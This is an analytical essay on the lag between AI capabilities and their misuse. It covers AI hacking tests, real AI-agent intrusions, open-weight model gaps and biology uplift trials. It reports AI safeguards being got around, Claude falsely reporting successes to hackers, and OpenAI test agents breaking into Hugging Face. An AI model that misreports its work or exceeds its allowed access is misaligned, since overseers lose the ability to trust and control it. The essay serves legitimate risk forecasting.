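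### Misuse that never came

All these histories are biased toward short lags, because they cover only technologies that somebody misused. Suppose ten dangerous capabilities appear, and within 20 years criminals have used three of them, after 2, 4 and 17 years. A historian who studies only those three will find an average lag of under eight years. If misuse were equally likely in every year, the historian would estimate a 48% chance that the next capability is misused within five years. Including the other seven capabilities' 140 years without misuse lowers the estimate to 9%.

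Estimates of how long lawful adoption takes have the same problem. Fink and his co-authors chose technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, so inventions that failed to spread could not lengthen the average.

Mandiant found no known attacks on 72% of the software flaws disclosed in 2023 for which someone had published a working exploit or a demonstration. The methods were public and free, but the difficulty of the attack and the value of the target still mattered. Criminals quickly exploited a simple flaw in a WordPress payment plugin, but took much longer to exploit one in Fortinet's security software, even though attack code was available immediately. The Fortinet attack was harder to carry out, and its likely targets had several other defences.

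Missing records can also push the estimates in the opposite direction. Young and Yung believed that most of the attacks they had described were covert and that investigators would usually miss them, so some misuse that seems never to have happened may have gone undetected. Historians can also choose a starting date too early. Once extortion by encryption became common, people looked for earlier cases and found the 1989 floppy disks, but they search less hard for the first demonstration of a crime that never became common.

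Failed attempts are easy to overlook too, including several by groups that tried to make biological weapons.

### Nuclear weapons

The deployment cost of nuclear weapons has stayed high, and no terrorist group is known to have built one in the 81 years since the first test. The United States, then the richest state in the world, tested the first one on 16 July 1945 and bombed Hiroshima 21 days later. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and nine states now have them.

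The hard part of building a nuclear weapon is getting the enriched uranium or plutonium, not designing the bomb. In an experiment that began in 1964, an American weapons laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and by 1967 they had produced a design that the laboratory judged credible. The wartime American bomb project cost about $2 billion, and more than 80% of that was spent on the plants that made the uranium and plutonium. These materials are still difficult to make, and governments guard them, inspect one another's plants and have sometimes threatened or bombed countries that tried to produce them.

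Policy is therefore part of the reason nuclear weapons did not spread further. Without inspections and threats, more states would probably have built them, and some might have lost control of their material. Motive mattered too, since several countries that could have built a bomb chose not to.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, because the main techniques are well known and rivals can match the best models within months. This is a good objection to treating AI models like warheads, but the nuclear comparison can still fit a particular misuse of AI if most of the cost of that misuse is for something physical that a better model can't supply. The price of that input would then determine how long the misuse is delayed, however cheap the model became.

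### What a forecaster can take from these lags

The lags run from zero to 17 years, and some have not ended, so an average would mean little. Measuring from the arrival of the last obvious missing input narrows the range considerably. CryptoLocker appeared less than five years after bitcoin, and Islamic State's armed drones appeared less than four years after the Phantom. However, these shorter lags come from a few cases where misuse succeeded, and the missing input was much easier to identify once the attacks had started.

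A forecaster might also shorten old lags because adoption has generally sped up. In Fink et al.'s data, the lag falls by about 1.1% for each year later that a technology was invented. At that rate, a 17-year lag for an idea from 1996 would become about 12 years for an idea from 2026. For technologies invented after 1990 (in this sample, three generations of mobile network), the rate is 5.7% a year, and the same lag would shrink to about three years. Nobody knows whether either rate applies to criminals.

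Forecasters can still sort kinds of misuse by what each one lacks. An attack that needs a guarded material, or a way of collecting money that doesn't yet exist, may be many years away, and news about that missing input will be a better warning than news about models. An attack that needs only a cheaper or more reliable model faces fewer obstacles. The face-swapped videos of 2017 were an example of this second kind, and they appeared without delay.

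## Autonomous hacking: from tests to real attacks

Hacking comes closer than other misuses that AI might make cheaper to needing only a better model. The targets are already online, criminals already know how to sell stolen access or extort money from victims, and hackers don't need laboratories or rare materials. The timeline of AI hacking is also fairly well documented, because AI companies and governments test new models for hacking ability and security agencies investigate real attacks.

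| Date | In tests | In real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | An agent using GPT-4 exploits 13 of 15 known flaws | |
| November 2024 | Google publishes Big Sleep's find of an unknown flaw | |
| September 2025 | | Hackers use Claude against about 30 organisations |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview finishes a simulated attack on a small company network | |
| May 2026 | | Google reports that criminals had an attack on an unknown flaw, apparently built with AI |
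| September 2026 | | AI-assisted attacks begin a marked rise in Britain |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, attacks six recent versions of Firefox | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra takes over a better-defended simulated network in all 12 runs | Google reports a framework that attacked by itself, and Switzerland confirms five attacks by AI agents |

### Tests up to Mythos Preview

In April 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 the public descriptions of 15 known software flaws, and it exploited 13 of them. A run cost $3.52 on average and 40% of runs worked, so each successful exploit cost $8.80 in model use. When the researchers withheld the descriptions, the agent exploited only one of the 15, so it still relied mostly on people to find the flaws.

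Taking over a company's network requires many such steps in a row. The UK's AISI tests models' ability to do this on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work through alone. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI built a weak route into the network for the model to find.

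In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version finished it in six of ten. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, that version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had finished, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts according to the same source, and in two of ten according to gentic.news. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and 26% to 88% for six.

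At list prices, a run of 100 million tokens on this kind of range cost about $85 with Anthropic's earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. If Mythos Preview had cost the same, each success on The Last Ones would have cost about $283 at a success rate of three in ten and $142 at six in ten. Even at five times the price, a success would have cost less than 20 hours of an expert's time, which would cost $2,000 to $5,000 at the hourly rates Pesoli and colleagues assumed.

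### Was Mythos Preview a leap?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it claimed a large improvement in both finding flaws and exploiting them. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 scored about as well and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and reaches different conclusions about the two abilities.

Epoch AI judged that the leap in exploiting flaws was real. It combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. The sceptics were partly right, because some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models were already close to the maximum score.

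One test in the index consists of 405 smart contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. Smart contracts are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, so a thief who exploits one receives the money directly and needs no money mules. Mythos Preview exploited all 405 when it had eight attempts at each. But its training data may have described some of these thefts, so the result is weaker evidence that it could exploit contracts nobody has robbed yet.

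The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered defenders up to $100 million in credits to use the model, so they may have found more because they searched much harder. The security start-up AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than those earlier tools.

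Epoch AI concluded that the model was better at finding flaws mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That could still cut costs a lot, because people spend so much time checking reports. In Pesoli and colleagues' Firefox example, a model that sent Mozilla only the 22 reports Mozilla accepted would have cut the cost per accepted flaw by 42% to 59%, far more than halving the model's price would.

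### Zero Energy

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps and advice from Britain's NCSC. It imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route, so a model has to find its own way through. AISI spent five months building it and expected it to stay difficult for some time. Two models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

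| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The medians come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The headline figure of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 comes from the best run.

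Because the model succeeded in all twelve runs, its cost per success equals the cost of a run. Twelve runs is a small sample, but at 95% confidence the true success rate is above 78%. The lone attacker on RAND's scale, who has $10,000, could pay for 59 runs at the median price. The cost fell 2.6-fold between two models released about two months apart, although one pair of models is too little evidence to project that rate forward. In July, no cost per success could be calculated, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI said that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

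The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in. The 12 successes therefore show how well the model spreads through a network from inside, and a real attacker would also have to pay for getting in. If breaking in cost $1,000, a success would cost $1,168, and halving the model's price would save only 7%.

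The models also had no internet access, and the network had no cloud systems or real users whose mistakes an attacker could exploit, which probably made the test harder. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning the models can probably do more than they did in the test.

### What attackers did

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had stopped an espionage campaign it had detected two months earlier. It was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Claude sometimes reported successes that hadn't happened, so the hackers had to check its results. A state could already afford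 to hire hackers for this work, so the AI mainly let the same people attack more organisations.

Google Threat Intelligence Group saw less in the same period. Its February 2026 report covers attackers' use of Google's Gemini models in the last three months of 2025. Government-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia were working faster with Gemini, especially at researching targets, writing deceptive messages and fixing code, but none had gained an ability that fundamentally changed the threat. A Chinese group asked Gemini to help plan tests against particular American targets, and another tried to build an AI tool for checking code for flaws. Anthropic and Google each see mainly what people do with their own models, so both accounts could be accurate.

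The next step came in May 2026 with the zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI.

AI-assisted attacks in Britain began to rise markedly in September 2026. Martin reported that the NCSC attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks, combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The most prominent framework was ARTEX, which someone reportedly used to attack the European Commission. The NCSC added that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

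On 17 November, Google reported that an AI framework had, on its own, turned flaws into working attacks on real targets (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). Both state-backed groups and criminals were adopting frameworks in which several AI agents share the work, which sped up multi-stage intrusions.

Nine days later, Switzerland's cybersecurity agency gave figures for the country's first confirmed attacks by AI agents. There were five, and four succeeded. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, such as suppliers of electricity, water and telecommunications, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reported that nobody had identified the attackers and that the victims had come forward voluntarily.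 Four in five is therefore not a reliable success rate, because an organisation that blocks an AI agent may never notice it or may see no reason to report it.

In the same week, Italy's national incident response team described AI agents breaking into a large number of systems within a few hours. The Swiss cases are also relevant to the NCSC's warning of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. Such attacks had already led to break-ins in a neighbouring part of Europe, but not to loss of power or water.

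### The lags

| Capability | First test | First reported use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known flaws | April 2024 | September 2025 | 17 months |
| Finding an unknown flaw and preparing an attack on it | November 2024 | May 2026 | 18 months |
| Taking over a whole network, with a few human decisions | April 2026 | September 2025 | Minus 7 months |
| Taking over a whole network, with no human input | April 2026 | November 2026 | 7 months |
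| Taking over a better-defended network with no planted route | November 2026 | None known | Unfinished |

The 17-month estimate of the lag could be too long or too short. Anthropic caught the campaign because the hackers were using its model. If someone had done the same with a downloaded model a year earlier, no developer would have noticed. But one campaign is not widespread use. The lag is 29 months if measured to the rise that the NCSC saw in September 2026, and 31 months if measured to Google's report of a framework attacking by itself.

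The 18-month lag depends on Google's inference about how the criminals built their exploit, and on counting that exploit even though they may never have used it.

The lag is negative because passing the test requires more than a real attack does. A model passes The Last Ones only if it completes all 32 steps alone, whereas the hackers in 2025 could step in wherever Claude got stuck. Real companies may also have been easier targets than the test range. A test of full autonomy can therefore come too late to warn of attacks in which people do a small share of the work. The last completed lag also compares events that don't closely match, since Google's November report was about turning flaws into attacks and may not have involved taking over a whole network.

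The price of model use can't explain much of the first lag. At $8.80 per success, almost anyone could have afforded to exploit known flaws with AI in 2024. Attackers probably lacked a reliable agent and the skilled labour to build one, and many had cheaper ways to break in. ARTEX provided such an agent in July 2026, and wide use followed within about two months. This supports the view that cost caused the lag only if cost includes skilled labour, as the deployment cost does.

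In July 2026, OpenAI's own test agents broke into Hugging Face without any attacker having to meet any cost at all.

### How far open models trail

Attackers who can't get past the controls on closed models have to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. In July 2026, AISI measured that wait by giving open and closed models the same 70 short hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI then paired each open model with the closed model that matched its average success rate and compared their release dates.

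GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On the cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated the gap between open and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

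AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short-task results. It has only a few ranges, so one unusual network can change the result. When a model stalls, the testers can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a long plan. The ranges in that study had no active defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alerts.

Open models were also much cheaper to run in AISI's comparison at list prices. The cost per task includes only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

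| Closed model | Open model compared with it | Cost per task | Cost of a 100-million-token range run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | $15.17 against $6.12 | $85 against $46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 against $0.28 | $85 against $1.19 |

Five months after Opus 4.5's release, an attacker using it could switch to V4-Pro and pay about 45 times less for these tasks. At the yearly rates Gundlach and colleagues measured in science and mathematics, the cost would have fallen only two- to threefold in that time. If no other model had cut the price in between, V4-Pro's release was a cost collapse for anyone who needed only this level of ability. The comparison leaves out the hardest tasks, where failures raise the cost, and V4-Pro did worse on the ranges than on the short tasks. AISI also rented the open models from other providers, so its actual costs may have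 differed.

Epoch AI measured the gap with the same kind of index it had used for Mythos Preview. The index's tests mostly measure how well a model turns a known flaw into an attack. The index covers more kinds of test than AISI's 70 tasks, but it is less uniform. Some tests count a model as successful if any of 16 attempts works, while others allow one attempt. Epoch AI also read some scores off published charts, and for one test it had to estimate how many of the 898 flaws were exploitable.

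The best open model by October 2026 was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August. Its scores matched those of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Counting back from August gives January or February, when the best closed models were much weaker than Mythos Preview, while counting back from October gives March or April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests the later dates. In that case, GLM-5.3 was only four or five months behind when Z.ai released it.

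Anthropic's researchers also concluded this. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (29 September 2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview now existed outside the group of defenders Anthropic had trusted with it. In their simulated tests, simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also assessed GLM-5.3 and called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

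Epoch AI then gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The model built a working attack by itself for about $1,000 of computing, and the method worked against six recent releases. A user could have lost files and saved passwords just by visiting a malicious web page. Anthropic's $4,000 experiment with Opus 4.6 had produced only crude exploits against a weakened Firefox. The two experiments differed in many ways, but Epoch AI's used a model that anyone can download and attacked versions of Firefox that people were using.

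If open models keep trailing by 4 to 7 months, one should match GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy between January and April 2027. A date near April is more likely, because AISI found a larger gap on ranges than on short tasks. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its measurement whether open models would reproduce the recent jumps in closed ones. GLM-5.3 apparently reproduced them within weeks, which is one reason to take the forecast seriously.

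### How well the tests predict real attacks

A model that succeeds in every run on a range may fail against a company that is watching for attacks. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was monitoring alerts and responding to them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, reports results on separate short challenges. The model succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but it evaded detection 52% of the time, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

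If an attack has to slip past a security team three times, with a 52% chance each time, it succeeds 14% of the time. The model's cost per success then rises from $168 to about $1,200, which is still cheap. The lost opportunity may matter more to the attacker, because a failed attempt can alert the company and end the attack. Active defenders therefore reduce the danger more than the higher token cost alone would, but only at organisations that have them. The Swiss agency said that AI agents change their methods when defences respond, and Italy's incident response team noted that each of an agent's actions can look like ordinary traffic.

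Success on old flaws can also overstate how well a model will do on new ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser component into attacks, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The original test gives little indication of how much further the model could go, because 100% is the maximum score.

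Attackers may not need any of these abilities. SecurityBrief UK's *Zero Networks warns lateral movement eclipses zero-days* (2026) reported that Zero Networks studied 3.4 trillion activities at 400 businesses and concluded that intruders who abuse legitimate access are a bigger risk than unknown flaws. The company profits from that conclusion because it sells tools for limiting access inside networks. But in Verizon's figures for 2025, stolen credentials were also a slightly more common way in than software flaws.

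This is good evidence against forecasts of mass attacks on unknown flaws, but weaker evidence against AI-assisted hacking in general, since AI agents can also use stolen passwords. The weaknesses behind the British attacks included passwords that programmers had left in shared code and systems that required no password. AI was useful without outperforming these older methods, because it made them faster and cheaper to use against many organisations at once. In terms of the break-even rule, it lowered the cost of both new attacks and the attacker's best alternative.

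### How anyone knows that AI was involved

Investigators rarely see an attacker's model at work. The best evidence comes from a developer's own logs, as in Anthropic's espionage case, though logs don't show for certain who was using the model. Google had no such direct evidence for the zero-day of May 2026 and said only that it believed AI had helped develop the exploit. For attacks that use downloaded models, investigators have to rely on the tools attackers leave behind or on behaviour such as speed and the number of simultaneous actions.

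This kind of inference can be wrong in both directions. Ordinary automated scripts also work fast, so some attacks that victims blame on AI may not have used it. But a careful attacker who uses AI to write code and runs it by hand will look like any other hacker. Investigators have also known what to look for since the October reports on ARTEX, which could explain part of the rise in November.

AI also makes it harder to tell what kind of attacker is responsible. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed a year of attackers' use of AI and found patterns that cast doubt on judging how dangerous attackers are by their technical sophistication. If a model supplies the sophistication, a skilled intrusion is no longer good evidence that a state or an experienced gang carried it out. That would make the lags for particular classes of actor even less certain than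 the overall lags.

### Lambert's reassessment

Nathan Lambert, the researcher who estimated the scale of the copying from Claude, argued in the autumn of 2026 that the alarm about open models was exaggerated. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos Preview. Lambert thought GLM-5.3 had crossed the same capability threshold, yet its weights had been public for over a month and little had visibly changed. He concluded that releasing Mythos Preview openly in April would have been more or less fine, because it would have sped up existing trends in hacking without suddenly changing the risk.

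A run of critical flaws followed in October, including PHP2Shell in the programming language PHP. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was "nervous about it". He thought "fine" was the wrong word for anyone who hadn't expected a period of turbulence, and that he should have given more credit to people who had discussed the risks reasonably. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is one step among several. To use the Firefox attack, for example, a criminal still has to get people to visit the malicious page.

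The reports from November support parts of both positions. Attacks increased, partly because of cheap open models, as the people Lambert criticised had expected. But the increase began with old weaknesses and a packaged tool, and the most capable open model doesn't seem to have been essential. Attackers using ARTEX most often chose cheap DeepSeek models, which fits the idea that they look for the cheapest option that will do the job. No public report has described attacks that crippled infrastructure, which would have proved Lambert wrong.

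His argument would be harder to extend to the next generation of open models. Mythos Preview's best-known result on a range was against a weakly defended network with a planted route, and it succeeded in six of ten attempts at best. GPT-6.2 Astra needed neither advantage and never failed. Most attacks that AI agents have carried out so far were on organisations that had neglected basic security, and an open model with GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities would also threaten some that had not. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a study published in March 2026, estimated that AI systems able to run hacking campaigns lasting months were perhaps only years away if past progress continued. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted less than a day, so the remaining gap is in how long a system can operate and how well it can stay hidden, and tests so far have measured very little of either.

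## Biology assistance: costs beyond the model

GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network for about $168 in model use, and an attacker already inside the network would have had few other expenses. In biology, model use is one of the smallest expenses. In a laboratory trial published in February 2026, 77 beginners had free use of the best language models of mid-2025 for eight weeks. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens, which would cost $21 at an illustrative $15 per million, and could have spent up to 156 hours on lab work.

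Four of the 77 participants finished the main sequence of tasks, so the group worked up to 3,000 hours for each success. At $20 an hour, that is $60,000 of labour, compared with at most about $400 of tokens. Halving the price of tokens would cut the combined cost by a third of one per cent. These figures exclude the laboratory, equipment and materials, which the researchers supplied.

### What else an attacker needs

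Someone who wanted to misuse biology would need at least five complementary inputs besides the model. AI can reduce some of them much more than others.

| Input | What AI can do about it |
|---|---|
| Materials | Very little, since someone still has to obtain them |
| Equipment | Very little, since advice can't stand in for a laboratory |
| Hands-on skill | Some, by explaining steps and suggesting why an experiment failed |
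| Time | Some in planning, but little while living cells are growing |
| Secrecy | Some, since a model can replace a human adviser who might talk, but purchases and laboratory work still leave traces |

Scientists with no harmful purpose see a similar pattern. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers used AI heavily but that it helped less with experiments.

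AI assistance with biology is most useful to people who already have the other inputs. CSIS describes work from August 2026 in which researchers used specialised AI models to write thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They had nearly 300 made and tested, and 16 worked. The result was impressive, but it required expert staff, purpose-tuned models and extensive laboratory screening.

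### Models against virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. Working scientists routinely consult colleagues, so the comparison somewhat understates what an expert can do.

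Newer models have widened the gap. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares 13 models on a related test about human pathogens. All 13 beat the experts' score of 31%, scoring between 48.3% and 61%. Even the best model, Beam, missed 39% of the questions. The scoring is strict, since only exact matches count, but a partly wrong answer can waste weeks in a laboratory.

A model's high test score may not reflect how much a beginner can do with it. Uplift is how much better a person does with AI than with the means already available. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift on eight sets of computer-based problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex experiments. Those with access to models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate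 as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. The sample was also uneven, with ten people answering all the written and multiple-choice questions and the other 47 typically doing one coding task each.

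In 2025 the UK's AISI found that non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. If 10% of the internet group succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 34% of the model group did, not 47%. The participants only had to write a plan, not carry it out.

### Beginners in a real laboratory

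*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, using a harmless stand-in. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with safety classifiers switched off. GPT-5 became available in the sixth week.

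| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Kept cells growing, the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Core success the researchers had assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core success that outside forecasters expected | 27% | 12% |

Access to models made no measurable difference to whether participants finished the core tasks. But with only nine successes, the trial could have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

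The researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Mid-2025 models probably helped beginners a little, and almost certainly didn't make them five times as likely to succeed.

It's hard to say whether the trial makes real misuse look too easy or too hard. Participants had a legal, fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to find materials, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. A malicious beginner would have none of these advantages. But a determined attacker might practise for longer than eight weeks, and 40% of the participants who had a model never uploaded a photograph for it to examine.

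The trial is also already old. METR, one of whose researchers helped run it, puts its cost at $1.9 million and says four people worked on it for over a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR recommends a new trial about every six months, but in November *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) still described trials with stronger models as future work.

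Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and from RAND, reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks to find out where things had gone wrong. One task began with a planning step on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as getting this step right, and 12 of them went on to succeed, which implied a 21% success rate for the hands-on part. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan, which raises the rate to as much as 41%.

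Much of what had looked like clumsiness was therefore the result of bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes. The 41% may overstate how well beginners in general would do, because the people who ended up with a workable plan were probably more careful at the bench too. But if Rodriguez and colleagues are right, better models will remove part of the barrier even if beginners' lab skills don't improve.

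### Skills that pass from person to person

The older argument for reassurance comes from the history of weapons programmes. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, argues that these programmes are slow and expensive and rarely achieve what their backers expect, however much they spend. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so working with them takes tacit knowledge, meaning skills and judgement that nobody has fully written down. Newcomers learn these by working beside someone who has them. Secret programmes do even worse because keeping staff apart hinders this learning.

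Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, is the usual example. It had scientists with doctorates and, according to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, about $1 billion. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread biological agents around Tokyo and, as far as anyone knows, harmed nobody. It clearly had the motive, since it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its biological attacks failed because its scientists had little experience with such work, its leaders valued loyalty over competence, and it couldn't ask outsiders what it was doing wrong.

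The sect lacked things that money could not buy. A good AI adviser might have caught some of its errors without the risk of a human expert going to the police. It would have had less effect on the leaders' choices. One group's failure thirty years ago is weak evidence about what a more competent group could do.

Revill and Jefferson argued before chatbots existed that information technology was already eroding parts of tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They object that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to run a procedure in order and on time, and years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. American universities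 awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, so the basic skills are common. Jia and her colleagues think the simplest forms of misuse need little more than these skills.

One result of the trial supports the view that people can learn laboratory skills without a mentor. Growing cells was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet over half the people with no AI and no teacher managed it. The trial doesn't show that AI taught these skills, because both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship and not from reading, and the low completion rates on the harder tasks fit that view better.

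The disagreement is about how much difficult judgement a given misuse requires, and whether a model can supply it from a description or a photograph. Researchers have begun to test models on this. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published on 6 November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in reading raw and often ambiguous results. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI lists ways its models still fall short.

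### What developers and governments now think

Developers have become less willing to rule out that their models could seriously help people make weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model could probably give significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make known weapons. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe with the model's safeguards in place to be "very low but not negligible".

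In September 2026 Anthropic said that two of its 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. For its current models, it said "we cannot make that same assurance", as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*. Anthropic was expressing uncertainty and did not say that its current models had reached that level.

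The statement accompanied Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its cases concerned biology, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. In one, someone wanted help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. People who write grant applications usually have a laboratory, or expect to have one. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored activity, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. So the clearest cases so far look more like trained people trying to work faster than like novices, though Anthropic's logs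 would not show a novice using a downloaded model.

The head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, also warned on 13 October 2026 that AI could change the biological weapons threat. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported his warning alongside AISI's finding that models had got better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

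### What the quiet years show

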